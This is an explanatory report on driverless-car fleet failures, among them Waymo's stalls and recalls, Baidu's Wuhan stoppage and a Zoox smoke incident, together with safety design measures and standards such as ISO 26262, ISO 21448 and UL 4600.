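On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

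Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, citing Waymo's own data, gives a slightly different count of nearly 1,600 stoppages lasting at least two minutes. Describing these as stoppages rather than separate cars is probably more accurate, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 separate cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet.

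No part of any car had to break for this to happen. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, no car waits long. If 40 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits another half hour.

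The stopped cars also got in each other's way. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the dark traffic signals, which also held up human drivers.

Waymo suspended service that evening and sent its cars back to their depots in waves. It has since added a way to notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars can cross dark intersections without requesting human confirmation. This should prevent another queue of requests, but it also removes the human check from every dark intersection at once, so nobody will be there to correct the software if it misjudges some of them.

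### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer's count of at least 100 cars. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars, so up to about a tenth of it may have stopped, much as in the second fleet in the table.

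Other drivers ran into some of the stopped cars. CarScoops describes a video of one such crash in the centre lane of a highway and mentions at least two more collisions that day.

凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese report from a hundred days later, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. The cars then entered their *minimal risk condition*, the stable state an ADS enters when it can't continue its trip. In this case, they stopped where they were. One stopped car on a quiet street poses little danger, but a hundred stopped cars, some of them in highway lanes, block traffic and cause rear-end crashes.

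Baidu has not confirmed this explanation. Its cars returned to some outlying districts in August, but by September it had still not published the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Baidu has removed the fault or only reduced the number of cars exposed to it.

The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors. China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*) and resumed in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

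### Flooded streets and smoke

A failure in one car can reveal a fault that every other car in the fleet has. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The car's perception had worked. The fault was that on faster roads, the software might slow down for such water without stopping.

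Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on May 6. Later coverage suggests that the first limits weren't enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

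The smoke recall also began with one empty car, a Zoox robotaxi that drove into a fire scene on June 20. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had yet marked it off with cones. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with remote guidance. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles and released new software to them on July 15. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records no injuries, and Zoox found no other event of this kind.

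### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began in Phoenix, where one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days, presumably because one car after another reached the same closure and made the same mistake.

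Waymo took its cars off freeways on May 19. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles between June 16 and 29 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

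On November 6, Waymo made a change meant to keep its cars out of closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off freeway lanes, according to the recall filing (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). That brought the autumn total to 11 entries in 40 days, close to the spring's 13 in 38 days. Since Waymo's freeway mileage may have grown, these counts don't show whether the June update reduced the rate per mile.

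California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on November 11. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective actions for the May incidents. The ban covers driverless testing and passenger service, and lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo still operates on city streets in California, but it stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too.

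On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles for the closed-lane problem. By the end of the month, its only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents.

### The hand-signal recall

A second recall, filed the same day and also covering 4,488 vehicles, followed a crash on May 8. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the way ahead looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

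Waymo's car had recognised the officer's hand signal correctly. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the software didn't reliably keep following the command once the officer was out of sight. Uber's test car in Tempe had a related weakness. It discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo knows of no other collision from the hand-signal fault. It began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on November 6.

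### What changes as a fleet grows

A larger fleet meets rare situations more often, even if its software stays the same. If a car meets some situation once in 100 million miles on average, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week will meet it about once in 19 years. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, it will come up about every six months. If there are 50 such situations, one of them will come up every three or four days.

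A growing fleet can have more incidents even as its cars become safer per mile. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per million miles is falling.

Each regional event, such as a power cut, affects more robotaxis as a fleet grows, although the events don't become more frequent. If a fleet doubles, the operator needs about twice as many people to answer requests during the next outage, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

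### Injury and obstruction

Police or companies reported that nobody was hurt in the Wuhan stoppage, the smoke incident or the autumn closed-lane incidents, and the car in the San Antonio flood was empty. SFCTA's account of the power outage lists no injuries, and neither AutoSpies nor Tiền Phong mentions any from the hand-signal crash. Only the Wuhan stoppage and the hand-signal fault led to known collisions.

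On this evidence, none of these events was a catastrophe, and the San Francisco outage mainly obstructed traffic. But obstruction can cause harm that crash statistics miss, such as a patient dying because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the faults were harmless. Even if the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes were independent, the absence of collisions would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one entry in four ends in a collision. Several of the cars probably met the same closure, so the entries were probably not independent and the evidence is weaker still.

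Waymo's low average crash rates include the crashes that shared faults have already caused on city streets, but not those that a new shared fault could cause. Up to June 2026, its cars were in only about four fewer fatal crashes than expected from the city benchmark for human drivers. One fault that caused four fatal crashes in an evening would cancel that difference.

### Updates as remedy and hazard

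Identical software also has a large advantage, because a company can find a fault once and correct it in every car. When one human driver learns not to enter a flooded road, other drivers don't learn it too. Waymo changed the limits for 3,791 cars on the day that one of them encountered a flood. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an earlier case, in which Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. Waymo then updated all 1,212 affected vehicles within about two months.

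The fast response to the flood was a restriction on where the cars could drive. Changing how they drive takes longer.

| Fault | First known event | Update in all affected cars | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke (Zoox) | June 20, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | 25 |
| School buses (Waymo) | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 56 |
| Freeway construction (Waymo) | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 79 |
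| Hand signals (Waymo) | May 8, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | 182 |

The whole fleet keeps driving with the fault unless the company restricts its cars in the meantime. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives 32 million miles in 56 days. The school bus and freeway updates did not end the problems they addressed, so the table understates how long a full correction takes.

Updates can spread new faults as efficiently as they spread corrections. The August 2025 release behind the school bus violations reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA dates the first known event to September 22, so the weeks of limited use before the wider rollout apparently didn't reveal the fault.

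Releasing software to a few cars first limits the damage. Suppose a release has a fault that shows up once per million miles, and engineers need eight weeks to correct it after the first event. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, the fault would occur about 32 more times in that time. If only 5% of the cars had the new release, it would occur one or two more times.

But the fault would take five weeks on average to appear in the smaller group, compared with less than two days in the whole fleet. A fault that occurred only once in 100 million miles would take nearly ten years to appear in the smaller group. A staged release can therefore catch fairly common faults, but rare ones will usually reach every car before anyone notices them.

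Rolling out updates cautiously also delays repairs. Waymo's hand-signal update took about seven weeks to reach the whole fleet, and cars that had not yet received it could still drive off when they lost sight of a police officer.

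## Design measures for failures nobody predicted

A car with a fault, known or undiscovered, depends on its other built-in protections until an update corrects the fault. Designers can't build a specific defence against a failure they haven't foreseen, but they can restrict where the car drives, have it check for signs that something is wrong, and give it a safe fallback.

### Limiting where the car drives

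Keeping a car out of snow prevents it from failing there, however badly its software would handle the conditions. Operators can enforce some limits from outside the car, using a map boundary, a timetable or a weather forecast, so these limits work even when the car's software detects nothing unusual. Waymo relied on such limits after a flood swept away one of its cars.

Other limits depend on the car's perception. An ODD that excludes active construction zones helps only if the software recognises a construction zone, and Waymo's sometimes didn't. The same error then makes the car unsafe and prevents it from detecting that it has left its ODD.

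A car can also meet unfamiliar things without leaving its ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the detector's ODD, unlike a Chinese sign, but the network may not have learned it if only a few training images showed it. Designers can't list every such case in advance. Abrecht and colleagues explain that an ODD can only describe the world coarsely, because a full description of even one intersection would have to cover the lighting and the colour and texture of every object.

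If fog comes down mid-trip on a car whose ODD requires clear weather, the car has to drive outside its ODD until it reaches a safe place to stop. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a seminar of engineers and researchers, that the field still needs a common understanding of how much risk is acceptable while the car is outside its ODD.

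Operating limits reduce service rather than cause needless braking, and they can shift risk elsewhere. When Waymo took its cars off freeways, they could no longer enter closed freeway lanes, but trips between the same places had to use city streets, which have more pedestrians and intersections. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to show which route is safer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

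Designers can add an *out-of-distribution detector* to catch unfamiliar things inside the ODD. It scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A *distance* method measures how far the input lies from the training examples, often in standard deviations from their mean. A *density* method estimates how many training examples lie close to the input.

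In a hypothetical example, a network reduces each road image to one number for wetness. Half the training images show dry roads, with values around 0, and half show wet roads, with values around 10. The standard deviation within each group is 1.

| Road | Value | Distance from the overall mean | Distance from the nearest group | Density, compared with the centre of a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
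| Dry | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Damp | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 in a million |
| Flooded | 20 | 2.9 | 10 | Practically zero |

The overall mean falls in the gap between the groups, so measuring distance from it makes the damp road look more familiar than an ordinary dry one. Measuring from the nearest group or using the density method corrects this. But real networks describe an image with hundreds of numbers, and density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

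An *ensemble* method trains several networks for the same task and uses their disagreement as the score. If three networks classify the damp road as dry and two classify it as wet, the detector can raise an alarm, but it cannot detect a mistake that all five make.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared these methods on programs trained by reinforcement learning, using nine kinds of artificial anomaly. With thresholds set to catch 95% of anomalous moments, the density method also flagged an average of 61% of normal moments, the ensemble method 64% and the distance method 74%. These false-alarm rates depended heavily on the anomaly, ranging from under 1% to 95% for the density method. The programs weren't built for driving, so the percentages may not apply to cars.

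Tests on driving data show the same weakness. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), two older methods flagged ordinary tree trunks in lidar scans as unknown objects. In the scenes the paper shows, its new method did not make this mistake and still flagged armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats.

Unfamiliar inputs are also not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They then had a monitor reject photographs, at a setting that allowed 5% false alarms, and measured the share of people the detector found in the rest. That share rose only to about 65% with three standard unfamiliarity scores, but to 84.5% with a monitor trained on examples of the detector's misses.

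That advantage mostly disappeared in new conditions. On images with rain, snow or fog, the trained monitor reached 71.4%, compared with about 68% for the standard scores, and on sketches it did worse than two of them. Training on known misses seems to help mainly with similar misses.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but the car keeps moving while it waits. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this idea to the errors a car makes in predicting where other road users will go. In the classic version of such a test, the monitor adds up the evidence from successive errors, and its delay, counted in predictions, is roughly

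delay ≈ ln(predictions between false alarms) / D

Here D is the average evidence that each error provides once conditions have changed. If errors follow a normal distribution and their average rises by one standard deviation, D is 0.5. At ten predictions a second, a monitor that allows one false alarm an hour then takes about 2.1 seconds to react. Cutting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours raises the delay to 3.5 seconds, and at 40 miles per hour the car travels 80 feet in the extra 1.4 seconds.

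Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Let d be the share of seconds that are dangerous, h the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate in the other seconds:

share of alarms that are real = dh / (dh + (1 − d)f)

The table assumes that one second in 100,000 is dangerous and that the detector catches 95% of those.

| False alarms per ordinary second | Share of alarms that are real | Distance between false alarms at 30 mph |
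|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8 miles |
| 0.01% | 9% | 83 miles |
| 0.001% | 49% | 830 miles |

In the first row, a car that braked hard at every alarm would brake needlessly about 1,050 times for each time it was right, and other drivers would soon rear-end it. Designers therefore have to choose a mild response, such as slowing slightly, or accept more missed dangers. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe was an attempt to cope with false alarms.

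### Different sensors and separate channels

A second channel can catch an error that the first does not flag as unusual. If two channels each miss a danger with probability p and fail independently, both miss it with probability p².

Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, showing that a car fails less than once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a failure. If the car fails only when two independent channels fail in the same mile, each channel needs a failure rate below one in 10,000 miles, and about 37,000 failure-free miles per channel would be enough to show that.

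The same reasoning applies to *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and the computer uses the majority result. If three programs fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3p². *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which p is one in a million, so at least two programs fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

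The best-known test of independence is reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and all of them then ran on the same million random cases.

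The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Students from the two universities made some of the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't explain them all.

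Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. A recent repeat of their experiment supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and ran the 48 programs that passed the entry test on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. On average, a single program failed in 387 cases and a majority vote of three programs failed in 131, a threefold reduction. Independent failures would have given a reduction of more than a thousandfold. Still, about 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

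Neural networks make shared mistakes too. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with different designs, training data and starting values. Even the most diverse networks' errors had a correlation close to 0.60. For two networks with the same error rate p and correlation r,

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each network's error rate p is 1%, two independent networks are both wrong once in 10,000 images. With an error correlation r of 0.60, they are both wrong about 60 times as often, so adding the second network only reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.6%. Gottschalk and colleagues were able to remove the correlation through training, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the object, to simulate different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still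 far from independent. All of these tests used small academic image sets.

Results from real sensors are similar. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one on the same street scenes and recorded which objects each found. The "if independent" column shows the product of the two miss rates.

| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
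|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 metres | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

At distances under 10 metres, both detectors missed the same object nearly twice as often as they would have if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was still only about 0.16, so using different sensors helped a good deal. The miss rates are high partly because these are research detectors that had to place each object accurately from a single frame. A car that tracks objects over time should do much better.

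Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that no voting rule can recover an object that every detector missed. At under 10 metres, the best possible rule for combining the two detectors' outputs would find 94.8% of the objects. A network that combines the raw data could do better, because two faint signals may be enough together.

The best rule for avoiding misses is to brake when any channel reports an obstacle, but the car then also brakes for every channel's false alarms. If each of two channels reports a nonexistent obstacle every 100 miles, the car brakes needlessly about every 50 miles. Requiring both channels to agree would remove most of the needless braking, but then a miss by either channel would be enough to cause a crash.

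Channels can also fail together for physical reasons. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list rain, snow and fog among the conditions that scatter light, which cameras and lidar both depend on. Bad weather affects radar much less. Possenti and colleagues also warn that software can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it, so the car may keep driving without its backup.

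Testing can't easily rule out shared failures. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. If the programs failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, which is roughly a thousand times less often. Yet a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

### A simple checker that can overrule the planner

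Designers can also use the second channel to check the first. In this *doer/checker* arrangement, a complex planner (the doer) proposes a path, and a much simpler program (the checker) tests it against explicit rules. If the path breaks a rule, the checker rejects it and makes the car do something safer, usually braking. Engineers can inspect the checker line by line, so they don't have to prove that the planner is always right.

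The best-known set of rules is *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017. Its central rule is that a car must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it even if that vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The minimum gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front one. The formula assumes the worst at each step. During its response time ρ, the rear car might still be accelerating at up to a, and the first two terms give the distance it covers. It then brakes at no less than b, which takes the distance in the third term. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the front car if it brakes at its maximum, B.

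If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within ρ, at a rate of at least b, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way, and places where a parked van might hide a pedestrian.

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. In the table, both cars travel at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), ρ is half a second and a is 2 m/s².

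| Rear car brakes at no less than | Front car brakes at no more than | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 metres |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 metres |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 17 metres |

If another driver cuts in and leaves 35 metres, a checker using the first set of assumptions makes the car brake, while a checker using either of the other two doesn't. The last set allows the car to follow at 17 metres, where it could hit the car in front if that car brakes at 8 m/s². Troubitsyna and colleagues also warn that a checker can restrict the planner too much. They consider how to resolve disagreements between the checker and the planner an open problem, since the checker may be wrong. Companies rarely publish how often their checkers intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much needless braking they cause.

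A checker is good at catching a reckless plan based on correct information, but it needs to know the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. If it gets these from the planner's list of objects and the vehicle is missing from that list, the checker has no gap to calculate and approves the plan.

Suppose that, in a million miles, a planner makes 100 dangerous plans through its own mistakes and one because perception missed an object. A checker that stops 99.9% of the planning mistakes but shares the planner's perception reduces the total from 101 to 1.1. About 90% of the remaining danger comes from perception, so a better checker with the same perception would hardly reduce it.

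A checker that used Uber's list of objects would probably have failed in Tempe too, because the list lost the pedestrian's movement whenever her label changed. Volvo's emergency braking had its own sensors, but Uber had switched it off. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, which is a practical drawback of giving a checker its own sensors.

### The minimal risk condition

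The simplest way for a car to reach a minimal risk condition is to stop in its lane, which requires working brakes and very little perception. But a stopped car may block an ambulance or cause a rear-end crash, as in Wuhan. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but to do so it must steer, find a free space and check that nobody is in the way, possibly just after its perception has failed.

A fallback manoeuvre can do harm, as one did in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

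Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling out of traffic is often sensible, and many human drivers would do it. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that a camera had the woman's legs in view during the dragging, but that the system didn't classify or track them. The software therefore began to pull over without having detected that she was under the car.

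A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would know that the pedestrian must still be nearby, even if out of sight. Waymo's hand-signal fault similarly involved a police officer who was no longer in view.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after this kind of crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would find a failure that rare, but a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

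A car that stays put after more crashes also blocks the road more often, including after trivial crashes. This is probably a good trade after any contact with a person, because a blocked lane usually delays traffic by a few minutes. It is less clearly good after a light scrape on a freeway, where a stopped car is a hazard. No single manoeuvre is safest everywhere, so the fallback also depends on the car interpreting the situation correctly, often when it is least able to.

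### Remote assistance

If the car has stopped or slowed down because it can't interpret a situation, it can request help from remote staff, who look at its camera images and answer a question, such as whether a traffic light is red, or suggest a way around an obstacle. In some services they can also guide the car as it moves slowly, as Zoox's staff did when one of its cars backed out of a fire scene.

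In a 2024 account, Waymo compared help from its remote staff to phoning a friend. It said its software doesn't rely solely on their input and stays in control of the car at all times. Koopman rejects the comparison because some of the staff's answers are essential to safety. He thinks robotaxis aren't currently viable for general use without remote staff, except within very tight limits, and he sets four conditions for the staff's help to work.

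1. The car has to recognise that it needs help.
2. The remote worker has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
3. The worker needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve it.
4. The company has to keep workers' own mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often can't correct them.

The first condition excludes most silent failures. A car that confidently classifies a person carrying plywood as a vehicle doesn't request remote assistance. Remote assistance mainly catches failures that another part of the system has already detected, so it can't make up for a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs.

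A live picture may not be enough to understand the situation. Koopman's examples are a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier and something trapped under its tires. In the Cruise crash, the car dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it.

Time is the main limit on what remote staff can do. Koopman estimates that a remote worker may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 880 feet in 20 seconds. In Tempe, the car first detected the pedestrian only 5.6 seconds before the crash. Remote staff can therefore help a car that has stopped or can safely wait, but they can't prevent a sudden collision.

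The fourth condition failed in Austin when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. That answer determined whether the car passed the bus, even if Waymo is right that its staff don't drive the cars.

Cruise said in 2023 that its driverless cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas, and that it had about one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. At that rate of assistance, an average of about 30 cars in a fleet of 1,000 would need help at a time. If requests were independent, the number would seldom exceed 47, so 50 workers would nearly always be enough.

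Requests for help aren't independent when something affects a whole city, as San Francisco's power outage showed. If 300 of the 1,000 cars needed help at once, having a worker ready for each would take six times the staff. Koopman treats the number of workers as a question of economics as well as safety, because a service that needs too many may not cover its costs.

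## What standards and regulators require, and how safe is safe enough

A company decides for itself how many remote workers, sensors and backup channels its cars need, but a regulator or court may later ask it to justify the decision. Engineering standards describe how to make these decisions and what to document. US carmakers mostly follow them voluntarily. Koopman writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the car industry is unique because, in practice, nobody expects its products to conform to its safety standards.

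### Malfunctions: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm from malfunctions and sets the failure targets for car hardware. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in its context (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). After engineers calculate a risk, deciding whether it is acceptable therefore still requires a moral judgement.

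To find a hazard's safety class, from A to D, engineers combine the hazard with a driving situation and give the pair three ratings.

| Rating | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure to the situation | E1: less than once a year for most drivers | E4: on almost every trip |
| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

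The standard gives the class for each combination in a table, and adding the three numbers produces the same result. A sum of 10 is class D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a driverless car has a sensor that keeps it from moving while someone is trapped underneath. If the sensor fails, the car may drag that person, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco.

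| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering fails at freeway speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Sensor fails while someone is under the car | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | A |

Both failures can kill, and nobody in the car can prevent either. The sensor falls in class A instead of class D only because its exposure is low, and the standard sets no numerical limit on hardware failures for class A.

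The lower rating makes sense for one car, because a broken sensor does no harm until someone is under the car. But engineers rate exposure per vehicle, so the rating stays at E1 no matter how large the fleet gets. At Cruise's estimated rate for such crashes, a fleet of Waymo's size would have one every few weeks or months.

Risks that are each rated low can also add up. If a failure in one rare situation kills one person per 10 billion miles, that is less than 1% of the US death rate, but about 120 such situations would together match that rate. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require companies to calculate this total, and that companies usually check each hazard separately.

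They also see controllability as a potential problem for cars with no driver. The cautious solution is to rate every hazard C3, which would raise a hazard rated S3, E3 and C1 in an ordinary car from class A to class C.

### Harm without a malfunction: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that a system can cause while working as built, under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. For example, a network may label a person carrying plywood as a vehicle without any malfunction. Such harm can come from incomplete specifications or from technical limits, such as a camera's poor view into low sun. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour.

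The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are invented.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: the car ahead brakes gently on a dry road | Area 4: a pedestrian in a chicken costume, whom the car would detect |
| Hazardous | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera | Area 3: a person hidden behind plywood, whom the car would misclassify |

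Developers shrink area 2 by changing the design or by restricting where the car drives. Area 3 is harder to shrink because they can't list the scenarios in it. They look for them by analysing the design, simulating unusual situations and driving on real roads, and each one they find moves to area 2. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

The Good-Turing estimate is one way to make that argument. Suppose a fleet logs 400 hazardous surprises in a million miles, including four of kinds seen only once. The next surprise then has about a 1% chance of being a new kind, so the fleet should meet about four new kinds per million miles. If one in 1,000 of these new surprises kills somebody, unknown hazards cause 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a third of the US road death rate from all causes. If one in 100 kills somebody, unknown hazards cause four deaths per 100 million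 miles, more than three times the US rate.

The developer can't tell from four surprises which of those proportions is right, and has to support it with other evidence, such as simulations of how the car responds to unfamiliar objects. Koopman and Widen add that the standard relies on developers being able to write a complete enough specification before deployment, which a long tail of rare situations puts in doubt.

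### AI components and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the two standards to components that use AI. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component, manage its training and test data as carefully as its code, and argue that its remaining errors don't create an unreasonable risk. It is a *publicly available specification* (PAS), which ISO can publish before reaching the level of agreement needed for a full standard.

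UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), covers the whole driverless system. Koopman led its drafting, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. The standard requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It includes long lists of things a developer might otherwise forget. It also strongly recommends adding up the risk from all hazards, and counts damage to property and the environment as well as injuries.

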